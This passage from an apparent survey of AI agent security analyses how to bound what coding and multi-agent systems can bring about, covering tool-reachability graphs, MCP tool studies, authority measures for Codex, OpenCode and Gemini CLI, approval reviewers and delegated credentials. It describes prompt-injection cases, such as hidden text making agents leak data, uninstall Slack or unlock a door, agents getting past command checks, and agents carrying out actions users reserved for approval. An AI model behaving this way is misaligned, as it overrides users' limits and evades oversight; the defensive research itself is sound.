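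An analyst can translate the facts into propagation rules. The research agent starts with web search and the ability to hand over to the operations agent. The first rule is that a handover starts the operations agent, which is mechanical because the framework makes the transfer. The second rule is that the operations agent can send an email once it is running and has an approval. This rule is conjunctive because it requires both conditions, and behavioural because the agent's model must choose to call the tool. The approval needs its own rule, whose type depends on whether a person or a program grants it.

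Wang and colleagues search the graph for risky routes from prompts to tools. Their search reports a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool if information from the prompt can reach the agent, and the agent can both reach the tool along control-flow arrows and supply its inputs. The search also follows arrows through policy nodes, so a tool that always needs approval still counts as reachable. This is suitable for finding an outer limit, but an analyst who wants the closure without behavioural rules must remove those routes separately.

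### How accurate the graphs are

The search reported 4,357 risky routes in 238 of 5,399 GitHub projects (4.4%). The abstract's figure of 238 risks is the number of projects. Two of the authors checked 100 reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the route existed but AgentFlow had overestimated how dangerous the tool was. Some tools could only read a database, for example, and others could only do arithmetic. So 98 of the 100 reports correctly identified what a prompt could influence, which matters more for a closure than how many were real vulnerabilities.

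In the AgentFlow paper, a further check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report found nine missed risks. The causes included tools attached at runtime and developers' own wrappers around system commands. AgentFlow's over-approximation therefore covers only connections that it can recognise in the code. The rate of nine in 100 applies only to agents without a report. The share of all risks that AgentFlow misses also depends on how many agents have reports and how many don't.

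On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 connections per project. Of two earlier tools, Agent-Wiz recovered a median of 4 nodes and no connections, and Agentic Radar recovered 2.5 nodes and 2 connections. These figures measure how much each tool reports, but not how much of it is correct. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds per project across the full collection.

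### Following data through a model call

An analyser can usually read a function's code to see which inputs affect its output, but a call to a language model has no such code. The program inserts values into a prompt, and the model returns text that the program may use as a command or a database query. The analyser misses real routes if it assumes that nothing passes through the model, and reports many false ones if it assumes that everything does. AgentFlow in effect makes the second assumption, because any text that reaches an agent may influence the inputs of any tool the agent can call.

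Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, tried to narrow this assumption. They found prompts in public Python programs, filled them with plausible values and ran them. This gave 8,119 pairs, each made up of an inserted value and an output. Three models from different companies labelled what happened to each value. The 25 labels include copying, translation, summarising and reduction to a yes or no. Their system, PRISM, rules out any influence only if every label on a value is one of four: the model ignored the value, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused. This was true of 7.0% of the pairs.

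They tested PRISM on 353 further pairs, each consisting of an inserted value and a dangerous operation in the same program. Reviewers judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could influence the operation. In the table, precision is the share of reported pairs that are real, and recall is the share of real pairs that the method reports. The ranges cover four models.

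| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Assume everything passes through | 31.2% | 100% |
| Ask a model about the whole route at once | 58.1–69.6% | 39.1–68.2% |
| PRISM | 69.7–73.5% | 88.2–93.6% |

The labels explain only a small part of the improvement. With GPT-5.5, PRISM's percentages correspond to 39 false alarms and 7 misses, although the paper's error analysis lists 17 of each. Assuming that everything passes through gives 243 false alarms, 204 more than PRISM. At most 38 of the harmless pairs carried any of the four labels, so most of the gain must come from PRISM's other step, in which a model reads the ordinary code to see whether the output can reach the dangerous operation.

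Xu and colleagues also measured how much the labels shorten a backward slice, which is the list of code that could affect a given result. Across 295 files, the average reduction was 1.1%.

Like other tests of a model's behaviour, PRISM cannot rule out an outcome, because its labels describe ordinary values and not those an attacker might write. Behaviour also differs between models. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce past vulnerabilities in which outside text had manipulated the model behind the open-source agent OpenClaw. Only six still worked on the two models they tried, and they attribute the failure of the rest to the models' safety training. If an operator switched to another model, some of the others might work again with no change to the code. A closure should therefore assume that everything passes through, and PRISM can help decide which of the resulting "maybes" to examine first.

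### Reading the descriptions of 12,230 tools

An agent's code may name a source of tools without listing the tools. This is common with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where the application that runs the model connects to servers, programs that each offer one or more tools. Each server sends the name, description and input format of its tools, and the model chooses from the combined list.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. They looked for three abilities: bringing in text from outside, reading private data and sending data out. Instructions hidden in outside text might cause an agent with all three to send private data to a stranger. A language model classified the tools from their descriptions and input formats, and three reviewers checked the results. They classed 5,666 tools as potentially risky at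 this stage. The researchers then tried the tools in a real application and confirmed that 1,062 of them, on 370 servers, had at least one of the abilities.

The other 4,604 tools may still be harmful. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers could not obtain, and others needed complex environments or did not run reliably. An analyst who wants an over-approximation should therefore start from all 5,666 tools and treat the 1,062 as a minimum.

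Among the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Taking one tool from each group gives about 37.6 million combinations, too many to review individually, but a closure needs only the three abilities and one conjunctive rule. Only two servers provided all three abilities by themselves, so in most cases the user completes the set by installing several servers.

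The agent can reach the outcome if it has the abilities, but an outsider who plants the text also needs the model to follow the hidden instructions, so the rule for outsiders depends on the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues built ten combinations of tools and tried each ten times, with the application set to run tools without asking the user. Test data leaked in 36 of the 100 attempts. In a further test of one combination, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the instructions. All four are older models, so these rates are weak evidence of how current ones behave.

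### How errors multiply along a chain

Measured against the reviewers' labels, the classifier in Zhao and colleagues' study had a precision of 85.5% and a recall of 98.0% per tool. If an analyst used it without reviewers to find chains of three tools, and its errors were independent, the results would be:

- Chance that all three links of a flagged chain are genuine: 0.855³ = 0.625, or 62.5%.
- Chance of finding all three links of a real chain: 0.980³ = 0.941, or 94.1%.

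More than a third of the flagged chains would therefore contain at least one false link. Longer chains are worse.

| Links in the chain | All links of a flagged chain are genuine | All links of a real chain are found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 20.9% | 81.7% |

The classifier's precision was lowest, at 81.1%, for tools that send data out. Multiplying the separate rates for the three abilities gives 59.9% instead of 62.5%, and 94.7% instead of 94.1%.

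The errors may not be independent either, because the model read all of a server's tools together and could have misunderstood several for the same reason. If false links always occurred together, 85.5% of flagged three-link chains would be genuine, and if they never did, 56.5% would be. The model would find 98.0% of real three-link chains if missed links always occurred together, and 94.0% if they never did. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the true error rates could be higher.

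A closure is less fragile than a single chain because it needs only one working route. Suppose an agent has two tools for each of the three abilities and the classifier's errors are independent. The classifier would find at least one tool for every ability 99.9% of the time. If it flagged two tools for each ability, at least one complete chain would be genuine 93.8% of the time. Manual checking is therefore most useful where only one tool provides an ability.

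### Reading the code behind the tools

A tool can do more than its description suggests. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a text-editing server whose file-viewing tool builds a system command from the folder name it receives, so a caller could use a specially written name to run other commands. Someone working from the description would record only that the agent can view files, but the closure should also include the ability to run commands.

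The analyser MCP-BiFlow first works out which code handles each tool, which is difficult because servers register tools in many ways. It then traces data from the agent's request to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and from outside content or private data into the tool's reply. The second path matters because the reply goes back to the model and may influence its next call.

MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other tools found 11. Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 repositories of MCP servers. After merging near-duplicates, they had 549 groups of suspicious paths in 424 servers. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, and 111 of them let a caller execute code. They reviewed only the highest-risk results and applied strict standards before reporting a flaw to its developer, so 87 in 15,452 is not an estimate of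 how common such flaws are.

The two MCP studies also count different things. Zhao and colleagues class an email tool that works as intended as risky, but it isn't a vulnerability in Hou and colleagues' sense. A closure needs to include both intended abilities and flaws, because an agent can use either.

The AgentSecGraph analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) searches more broadly, for any operation that could affect security, such as running a command, writing a file or using the network. It found 23,866 candidates in 65 of 67 agent repositories, and the whole analysis took 50.8 minutes on one laptop. These candidates are places to check and aren't necessarily vulnerabilities. Cui illustrates this with three tools that contain the same command operation. The first passes the agent's input to it, the second replaces the input with a fixed value, and the third checks the input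 against a list of allowed values.

To tell such cases apart, AgentSecGraph searches for evidence that an agent's input can reach the operation and for anything that might guard it. It found evidence of a connection for 9,821 candidates (41.15%) and of a possible guard for 3,075 (12.88%). Missing evidence is only a weak sign that no connection or guard exists, because the analyser traces values mainly within nearby code. It found a connection for 84% of the operations that write files but for only 2% of those that control a browser. A candidate should therefore stay in the closure unless the code shows that the agent's input cannot reach it, as with the fixed value.

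Guards matter a great deal in practice. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests, and protections or limits on use kept 20 of them from qualifying as vulnerabilities. Of the other two, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting further checks.

### What the code does not show

AgentSecGraph found no explicit evidence of privileges for any of its 23,866 candidates, and it does not try to infer which account a program will use. Operators often supply credentials only when they deploy a program, so the source code may contain a database call but not the account behind it. Depending on the account, that call might only read a table or might delete the whole database. In the coding-agent example, rule 2 depends on a credential in the test system's settings, which an analysis of the repository alone would miss. The analyst has to get this information from the running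 system and whoever manages its accounts.

A server may also use one account for all its callers. Suppose a company's document server can open any of the company's stored files, and an intern's agent asks it for the payroll. If the server does not check who is asking, it acts as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and the agent gets the file. The tool's description would be "open a document" whether the server used the intern's account or the shared one. Hou and colleagues mostly leave such authorisation flaws out of their study. When computing a closure, the analyst should assume that every caller can do everything the shared account allows, unless the analyst can show that the server limits what that caller can do.

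Tools can also appear after the analysis. Because an MCP server sends its list of tools when an agent connects, whoever runs the server can add one without changing the agent's code. MCP-BiFlow can also miss tools whose handling code the server generates while running. Missing tools make the closure too small. An operator can reduce the risk by saving the list at each connection and recomputing the closure whenever the list changes. If someone else controls the server, a cautious analyst can assume, as Spiessens and Van Roy do for an unknown party, that it may do anything its connections allow.

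None of these methods can find a channel that nobody intended and no code declares, such as those in the July 2026 incidents. AgentFlow also does not cover finished products such as the coding agent Claude Code. Such a product's capabilities depend partly on how its user configures it, so an analyst may learn more by running the configured product and recording the results.

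## Measuring what three coding agents can bring about

Chen and colleagues read the source code of three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, and tested them. Each agent has several modes, which change what it may do without asking, and the study covered 13 configurations. The study's method, AuthorityLens, starts from a fixed list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and finds the smallest groups of principals that can produce each one, whereas a closure starts from an agent's abilities.

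### A bank payment

Chen and colleagues introduce their measures with three versions of a bank that owes a client compensation. The outcome is that the money arrives in the client's account. Requesting or approving the payment does not count by itself.

| Bank | What the case handler can do | What the payment reviewer can do | Smallest group that can pay the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing with payments | There is no reviewer | None |
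| B | Pay directly | There is no reviewer | The case handler |
| C | Request a payment | Approve a request | Both together |

A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of principals that can produce an outcome but could not do so if any member left. In bank B, the case handler can make the payment alone and is therefore such a group. The case handler and a colleague could also make the payment together, but that pair is not minimal because the colleague is unnecessary.

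Three measures follow from these coalitions:

- System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can produce at all, whoever has to take part.
- Authority Separation is the average number of principals needed. It takes the size of the smallest coalition for each outcome the system can produce, then averages these sizes.
- Principal Authority describes one participant. For each outcome, the participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition that includes it, or 0 if there is none. The measure is the average of these scores over the whole list.

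If the payment is the only outcome on the list, System Authority is 0 in bank A and 1 in banks B and C. Authority Separation is 1 in bank B and 2 in bank C. The case handler's Principal Authority is 1 in bank B and ½ in bank C, where the reviewer's is also ½.

The same arithmetic works for a long list. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the main agent can produce 318 outcomes alone and 279 more if the user approves. Neither can produce the other two. The agent's Principal Authority is therefore

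(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

The user's is (279/2) / 599 = 0.233.

The scores for an outcome don't add up to a fixed total. If two agents can each delete a file alone, both score 1. A participant can also have a positive score without being indispensable. For example, if one agent can delete the file alone and two others can do it only together, the first scores 1 and the others score ½ each, even though the first doesn't need them.

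### What the researchers tested

Of the 599 outcomes, 146 concern files, 107 the environments where programs run, 99 software development, and 57 identity and access. The remaining 190 cover networks and services, databases, and applications such as email and calendars.

Each outcome has a contract that states the starting conditions and the required result. For example, to read a project's secrets file, an agent must obtain the file's contents, not just its name. Because the contracts don't specify a particular tool, Chen and colleagues could apply them to all three products.

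The starting conditions include the account, credentials and network connections that the outcome requires. Reaching 597 outcomes therefore means that Codex could produce each one on a computer that already had the necessary access, not that it could produce all 597 on an ordinary laptop.

The researchers read the code of one fixed version of each product to find the routes it allowed. They carried out the operations in controlled environments with invented data and credentials, and checked the results against the contracts. At least one test succeeded for every outcome on the list. To record a coalition as the smallest, the researchers also had to argue that no smaller group could succeed, and to record an outcome as unavailable, they had to explain what blocked each known route. They made 7,787 records across 13 configurations.

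Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals themselves. The results therefore show what can happen if a reviewer agrees, but not how often one would.

### The 13 configurations

Codex's "Approve for me" mode replaces the user with a reviewer called Guardian, a language-model agent. Gemini CLI's optional Model Review setting adds a language-model reviewer called Conseca to any of the tool's four modes. The middle columns of the table show the smallest number of participants that can produce each outcome.

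| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Not possible | System Authority | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval or Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
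| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan with Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

OpenAI's documentation says that Full Access removes Codex's file and network boundaries and its approval prompts. The main effect is that the agent no longer needs a reviewer for 279 outcomes, and the share it can produce alone rises from 53% to 100%. Full Access adds only two new outcomes, changing a password and activating a group membership, both in a login session that is already open. These are unavailable in the other modes because a reviewer can let a new command run outside Codex's usual limits but cannot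 lift the limits on a session that has already started.

Approval is a behavioural rule, so the two figures for "Ask for approval" can be read like the two totals in the coding-agent example. The agent can produce 318 outcomes if the user never approves anything and 597 if the user always does. In Full Access, both figures are 599.

In OpenCode, the choice of mode does not change the effective action space, as measured by this list. OpenCode's documentation describes Plan as exploring and planning without editing normal project files, and Explore as a helper that searches and reads without editing. Yet the main agent in Plan mode and the Explore helper can each produce all 537 outcomes alone, because both can use the shell and OpenCode does not confine the commands that run there.

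Gemini's Plan mode has the same name but a very different effect. It removes the shell, which reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Most of the remaining outcomes involve reading, and the agent can no longer delete files. Because one tool accounts for 476 outcomes, the length of a tool list is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

The other Gemini modes all reach the same 552 outcomes but differ in how often the user has to take part. Default requires the user for 473 of them and Yolo for only seven. Model Review adds a reviewer to all but 11 outcomes, which the agent can complete using output from a validation step that runs before the reviewer sees the request.

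### Why helpers duplicate authority and reviewers divide it

Adding an agent to a system can give the existing agent a substitute or a partner. Chen and colleagues call these effects authority replication and authority separation.

Unless the system narrows a helper's rights, a helper that Codex starts has the same permissions and approval settings as its parent. It can therefore do alone whatever the parent can do alone, and it needs the same reviewer for the rest. Both have a Principal Authority of 0.764, and the parent's score stays the same however many helpers it starts. Ten helpers create ten more ways to delete a file, but none of them needs another's agreement to act.

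A required reviewer has the opposite effect, because it joins the coalition that the agent needs. In Gemini's Yolo mode, turning on Model Review lowers the agent's Principal Authority from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450, without changing the number of possible outcomes.

Some helpers duplicate only part of their parent's authority. Gemini's Investigator has no shell, but it can produce 69 reading outcomes on its own. The CLI Help agent can only consult documentation and produces none of the listed outcomes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sub-agents of its coding agent Claude Code inherit the parent's permissions with additional tool restrictions. This suggests that they also duplicate only part of their parent's authority, but Chen and colleagues did not test Claude Code.

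In Codex's "Approve for me" mode, the reviewer, Guardian, has to approve 279 outcomes and can produce another 134 without the main agent. Guardian is nominally read-only, and 104 of those 134 outcomes are reads, but the restriction covers files and not everything else it can reach. For example, if Guardian has an open database connection, it can discard unsaved changes. These counts give it a Principal Authority of (279/2 + 134) / 599 = 0.457.

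These scores can understate one agent's effective action space because Chen and colleagues treat starting a helper as preparation, so the parent gets no credit for what the helper does afterwards. If an agent's only ability is to start a helper that can delete files, the helper scores 1 for deletion and the parent scores 0, although the parent can cause the deletion by giving the helper a task. This matters little in these products because the main agents can use the same routes themselves. For a coordinating agent with few tools of its own, the analyst should add a propagation rule from starting the helper to whatever the helper can do.

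### Which controls make a difference

A control changes these measures only if it changes which groups can produce an outcome. How much it has to block depends on the operator's aim:

- To make an outcome impossible, the operator must close every route to it.
- To make an outcome require more participants, the operator must close the routes available to the smallest groups or add a participant to each of them.
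- To reduce one agent's authority, the operator only has to deal with the smallest groups that include that agent. Other agents may still be able to act alone.

OpenCode's Plan mode closes one route but leaves others open, Gemini's Plan mode closes every route that uses the shell, and Model Review adds a participant to almost every route. An operator who looked only at the settings might assume that these three restrictions were similar.

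Controls also differ in when they apply. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask, from the sandbox, which limits what its commands can technically do. The sandbox still applies while a command is running, regardless of how the request looked when it was checked against the approval policy beforehand.

Chen and colleagues found that agents could avoid some command checks in Codex and OpenCode, and could then act on a resource without a reviewer unless a sandbox also protected it. An analyst should therefore treat a rule that depends on recognising dangerous commands as less secure than one that depends on a boundary around the resource.

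### How a fixed list makes the question manageable

Coding agents can keep starting helpers, and this unlimited creation is part of what makes the general safety question undecidable. Chen and colleagues handle it by grouping principals that have the same assigned authority into classes, such as "main agent", "Explore helper" and "user".

They prove that a finite set of runtime states is enough to calculate all three measures exactly. A runtime state is one possible situation of the running system, including which helpers exist. With n outcomes and k classes, the calculation needs at most (k + 1) × n states. For each outcome, the analyst keeps one state containing the smallest coalition and, for each class, one state containing the smallest coalition with a member of that class. OpenCode's Build mode has 599 outcomes and six classes, so the limit is 7 × 599 = 4,193 states, even if the agent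 could start helpers forever. The two system-wide measures need at most 599 states.

The scores for individual participants depend on the further assumption that if one member of a class belongs to a minimal coalition of a certain size for some outcome, every other member also belongs to one of that size, though perhaps in a different state. This is plausible for identical helpers, but it would fail if an operator gave one of them an extra credential and left that helper in the same class.

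The theorem shows that a suitable set of states exists but does not give a way to find it. Fixing the list of outcomes would not be enough by itself, because Tripunitara and Li proved that the safety question remains undecidable even for one named subject, object and right. The method is practical here because each product has few classes and a fixed version whose code people can read and test. The researchers still have to understand that code correctly to show that no smaller group can succeed.

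### The direction of the errors

If Chen and colleagues missed a route, the product may be able to produce more outcomes than they reported, so their count of outcomes is a lower bound. Their count of the participants each outcome requires is an upper bound, because a missed route might need fewer people or agents but cannot make a known route need more. In Codex, for example, they found eight outcomes whose usual method required a reviewer but that the agent could also produce alone by another method.

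The averages are less predictable. OpenCode's Authority Separation is 1, but finding a route to one more outcome that required both the agent and the user would raise it to (537 + 2) / 538, or about 1.002. Principal Authority can also rise or fall. If Codex's agent turned out to need no approval for one of the 279 reviewed outcomes, its score for that outcome would rise from ½ to 1, and the user's would fall from ½ to 0.

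Testing errs in the opposite direction from a closure, which is reliable when it rules an outcome out. A successful test reliably shows that an agent can bring about an outcome under the stated conditions, while a failed search shows only that it probably can't. An analyst who has both can concentrate on outcomes that are in the closure but that nobody has managed to produce.

The two methods also treat chains differently. AuthorityLens tests each outcome from its own starting conditions, so it does not determine whether the result of one outcome makes another possible. For example, reading a file of secrets is one outcome, and using an existing login to change a database is another. If the file contained the database password, an agent without a login could read the password and use it to change the database, but neither test would reveal this. An analyst could turn the tested outcomes into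 propagation rules, with the starting conditions in the tail and the result in the head, and compute the closure from them.

### What the averages conceal

Every outcome has the same weight, so printing the lines of a file in reverse order counts as much as making a private document public. Outcomes involving files make up 24% of the list and those involving identity and access less than 10%, so a control on files can change the average scores more.

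An operator with different priorities can change the weights. Suppose an operator cares only about forced deletion. The list has eight such outcomes, five inside the agent's workspace and three outside it. In Codex's approval modes, the agent can produce the five inside alone but needs a reviewer for the three outside. System Authority is then 8/8 = 1, and Authority Separation is (5 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 8 = 1.375. For Gemini's Plan mode, System Authority would be 0. Chen and colleagues say that equal weights are only a convention for comparing systems and do not reflect likelihood or harm.

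The measures also do not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid for a study of 1,053 testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests in a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests.

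Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic used these results to support making the reviewer the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In an earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer did less well, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the reviewer could be worse for someone who checks every action carefully.

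These rates come from Claude Code and may not apply to Codex, but they show why Codex's two approval modes can have identical rows in the table and still offer different protection. If an approver lets through 86% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, a second participant adds much less safety than you might expect from an Authority Separation of 2.

Two participants may also make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job", yet AuthorityLens counts it as a full separate principal. Anthropic tries to make its reviewer more independent by hiding the main agent's messages and tool output from it, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving an action.

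Many people also change the settings that such a study would measure. Chen and colleagues tested OpenCode and Gemini CLI without any saved approvals. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without an approval request. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If users of the tested products do the same, their agents may need fewer participants than the table shows.

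The products change quickly. Chen and colleagues used versions from August 2026 and privately reported the weaknesses in command checks to both developers on 25 September, so fixes could change the results. Two copies of OpenCode's documentation differ on whether Build mode prompts the user before working outside the project folder, probably because they describe different versions. Anthropic compared Claude Code with Codex using versions from 17 July, and OpenAI released a new Auto-review before Anthropic published the results on 7 August. After installing an update, operators should repeat the tests for at least the outcomes they most want to prevent.

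## Handing work to another agent: narrowed credentials and plain-language requests

A helper that Codex starts normally has the same permissions as its parent. Other systems pass work to an agent that already has its own tools and credentials. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether delegation from agent A to agent B carries A's authority, B's or neither. The answer determines how an analyst finds A's effective action space. If B can act only with a credential that A passed on, and nobody can widen that credential, A's own rights set the limit. If B carries out A's requests with its own rights, the analyst must add those rights to A's, along with the rights of every agent that B can ask in turn.

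### Credentials that can only get narrower

DelegateGuard (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) is a program that gives each agent a grant and checks every action that moves data against that grant. The grant names its holder and a purpose. It also lists the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to, and limits how many more times the work may be passed on.

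An agent can create a grant for another agent only if the new grant fits inside its own. The new purpose must fall within the old one, no list can gain items, and the number of further delegations allowed must decrease.

In the paper's example, an orchestrator (an agent that divides a task among others) summarises a confidential contract and asks a formatter to lay out the text. The table adds an archivist that files a copy. All three agents may handle the contract.

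| Agent | Operations | Destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Reply to the user; internal systems |
| Formatter | Transform, transmit | Reply to the user |
| Archivist | Read, transmit | Internal systems |

The orchestrator's grant allows 4 × 2 = 8 operation–destination pairs. The formatter and the archivist have two pairs each, all among the orchestrator's eight. Suppose the contract contains a hidden instruction to send clauses to an outside web address, and the formatter tries to follow it. DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because the address is not on the formatter's list. The orchestrator cannot add the address to that list, because the address isn't on its own list either.

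The same reasoning works for any number of levels. Write G₀ for the first grant and R(G) for all the combinations of data, operation and destination that a grant G allows. A child's grant fits inside its parent's, and a grandchild's fits inside the child's, so every descendant's grant Gᵢ satisfies

R(Gᵢ) ⊆ R(G₀)

If each of these sets lies inside R(G₀), so does their union, and the first grant therefore bounds the delegated rights of all the descendants combined. The analyst does not have to search through possible delegations, even if the agents keep starting helpers indefinitely. The take-grant model does require a search, because a subject in that model can also take rights from nodes other than its creator.

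The analyst still has to compute a closure to find out what the rights can achieve in combination, but only once, from the first grant. Adding starting abilities never shrinks a closure, so descendants that hold only parts of the grant cannot reach anything outside the closure of the whole grant.

This argument limits which actions the descendants can take but not how often. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses signed tokens that each cover one action on one resource. A token made from another must keep the same action and resource. It cannot allow more calls or have a longer lifetime than the token it came from, and it must allow fewer further delegations. Before each call, a gateway checks the chain of tokens from the latest back to the first.

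However, this rule compares each token only with its parent. Suppose an agent with a token for one payment gives each of three workers a token for one payment. Each token satisfies the rule, but the workers could make three payments between them. To limit the total, the gateway would also have to count all their calls against one shared limit.

A system that uses OAuth does not necessarily narrow credentials. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, so a chain of delegations needs several nested tokens. An extension called Token Exchange can record who is acting for whom, but it does not work out a narrower set of rights at each step, according to *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026).

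### What a narrow grant does not prevent

How well the limit works depends on the first grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried 45 attacks against DelegateGuard on five office workflows, including email sorting and code review. It blocked all of them when the first grant contained only what the task required. When the researchers added one outside web address to that grant, 30 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard still blocked the other 15, which used grants the user had already revoked, because revoking a grant also revokes every grant made from it.

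A narrow grant can also include a destination that outsiders can see. In longer tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9. All nine were in code review, where the agent was allowed to post a comment that outsiders could read. The researchers proved that no check that ignores a message's content can prevent such leaks, because it cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret. A closure computed from the first grant would list this leak, since the grant allows confidential data to be sent somewhere public.

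### Requests that use the recipient's own rights

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give an example in which no credential changes hands.

1. A user asks a text-message agent to read a new message.
2. The message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, a chat application.
3. The text-message agent forwards this request to the settings agent.
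4. The settings agent calls its uninstall tool.

The text-message agent has no uninstall tool, but it has the authority to remove Slack because the settings agent carries out its requests. The settings agent is a confused deputy. Narrowing the text-message agent's credential, even to reading only that one message, would not help because the uninstall tool runs with the settings agent's rights.

The outer limit of the text-message agent's effective action space is a closure computed with behavioural rules. It covers the agent's own rights and those of every agent its requests can reach, directly or through others. If the settings agent could ask a backup agent to delete old copies, the set would include that deletion too.

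Some systems send every message to all their agents, so each agent can reach all the others in one step. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with the AIOS-AutoGen framework. A search agent from an outside developer asked for the front door to be unlocked, and a smart-lock agent that received the message unlocked it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information can flow. Narrowed credentials limit what passes through the authority graph, but the request to uninstall Slack passes through the information graph. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write that "communication therefore does not imply authority", because a recipient's access still depends on its own tokens. This is true of permission, but the text-message agent does gain authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense.

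A separate check in AgentCap might help. If a policy marks a tool's input as sensitive, AgentCap rejects any value for that input that came only from untrusted content. If the policy marked the name of the application to uninstall as sensitive, the request would fail because "Slack" appeared only in the text message. The operator must think to mark that input beforehand.

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues propose, tracks the flow of information instead. While the agents work, it builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. One of its rules blocks a tool that makes a significant change if the graph contains a path to it from a tool that brings in unchecked outside content. In the Slack example, the path runs from the text message through both agents to the uninstall tool, so the rule applies whichever agent has the right to use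 that tool.

SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working memory after each user request. Otherwise, an earlier web search could make a later, unrelated request look suspicious. If a new request needs earlier material, SEAgent restores that material and its place in the graph. In the reported benchmark results, no attack succeeded. But SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, so it does not set an outer limit on what the agents can do.

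### How often a user's limit survives

Delegation can also go wrong without an attacker, for example when an agent passes on a task but leaves out a limit that the user set. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in 600 office tasks from eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user requests some work and reserves certain actions for their approval. In one, the agents must check supplier payments and prepare them as a batch, but must not issue any until the user approves, even though they have the tools to do so. An average task has about four required steps, three reserved actions and eleven tools.

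The researchers compared nine ways of organising the agents:

- a single agent
- groups of two, four or eight peers that can hand work to one another
- trees with one, two or three levels of supervisors, who divide the work among two to eight workers that use the tools
- a four-peer group and a two-level tree in which each agent has a specialised role.

The 90,000 reported runs cover six model configurations, with two defences as well as none. The table shows results for agents with no specialised roles and no defence. The columns for reserved actions and completed work are averages over five models. A limit counts as lost if it was missing or weaker by the time it reached the agent that acted under it.

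| Arrangement | Tasks with a reserved action carried out | Tasks with all required work completed | Limit lost, GPT-5.6 Sol | Limit lost, average of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Two peers | 0.8% | 87.0% | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| Four peers | 0.8% | 86.3% | 44.5% | 2.3% |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 85.7% | 42.0% | 1.9% |
| One-level tree | 2.7% | 93.9% | 63.5% | 2.5% |
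| Two-level tree | 11.7% | 98.1% | 37.0% | 3.7% |
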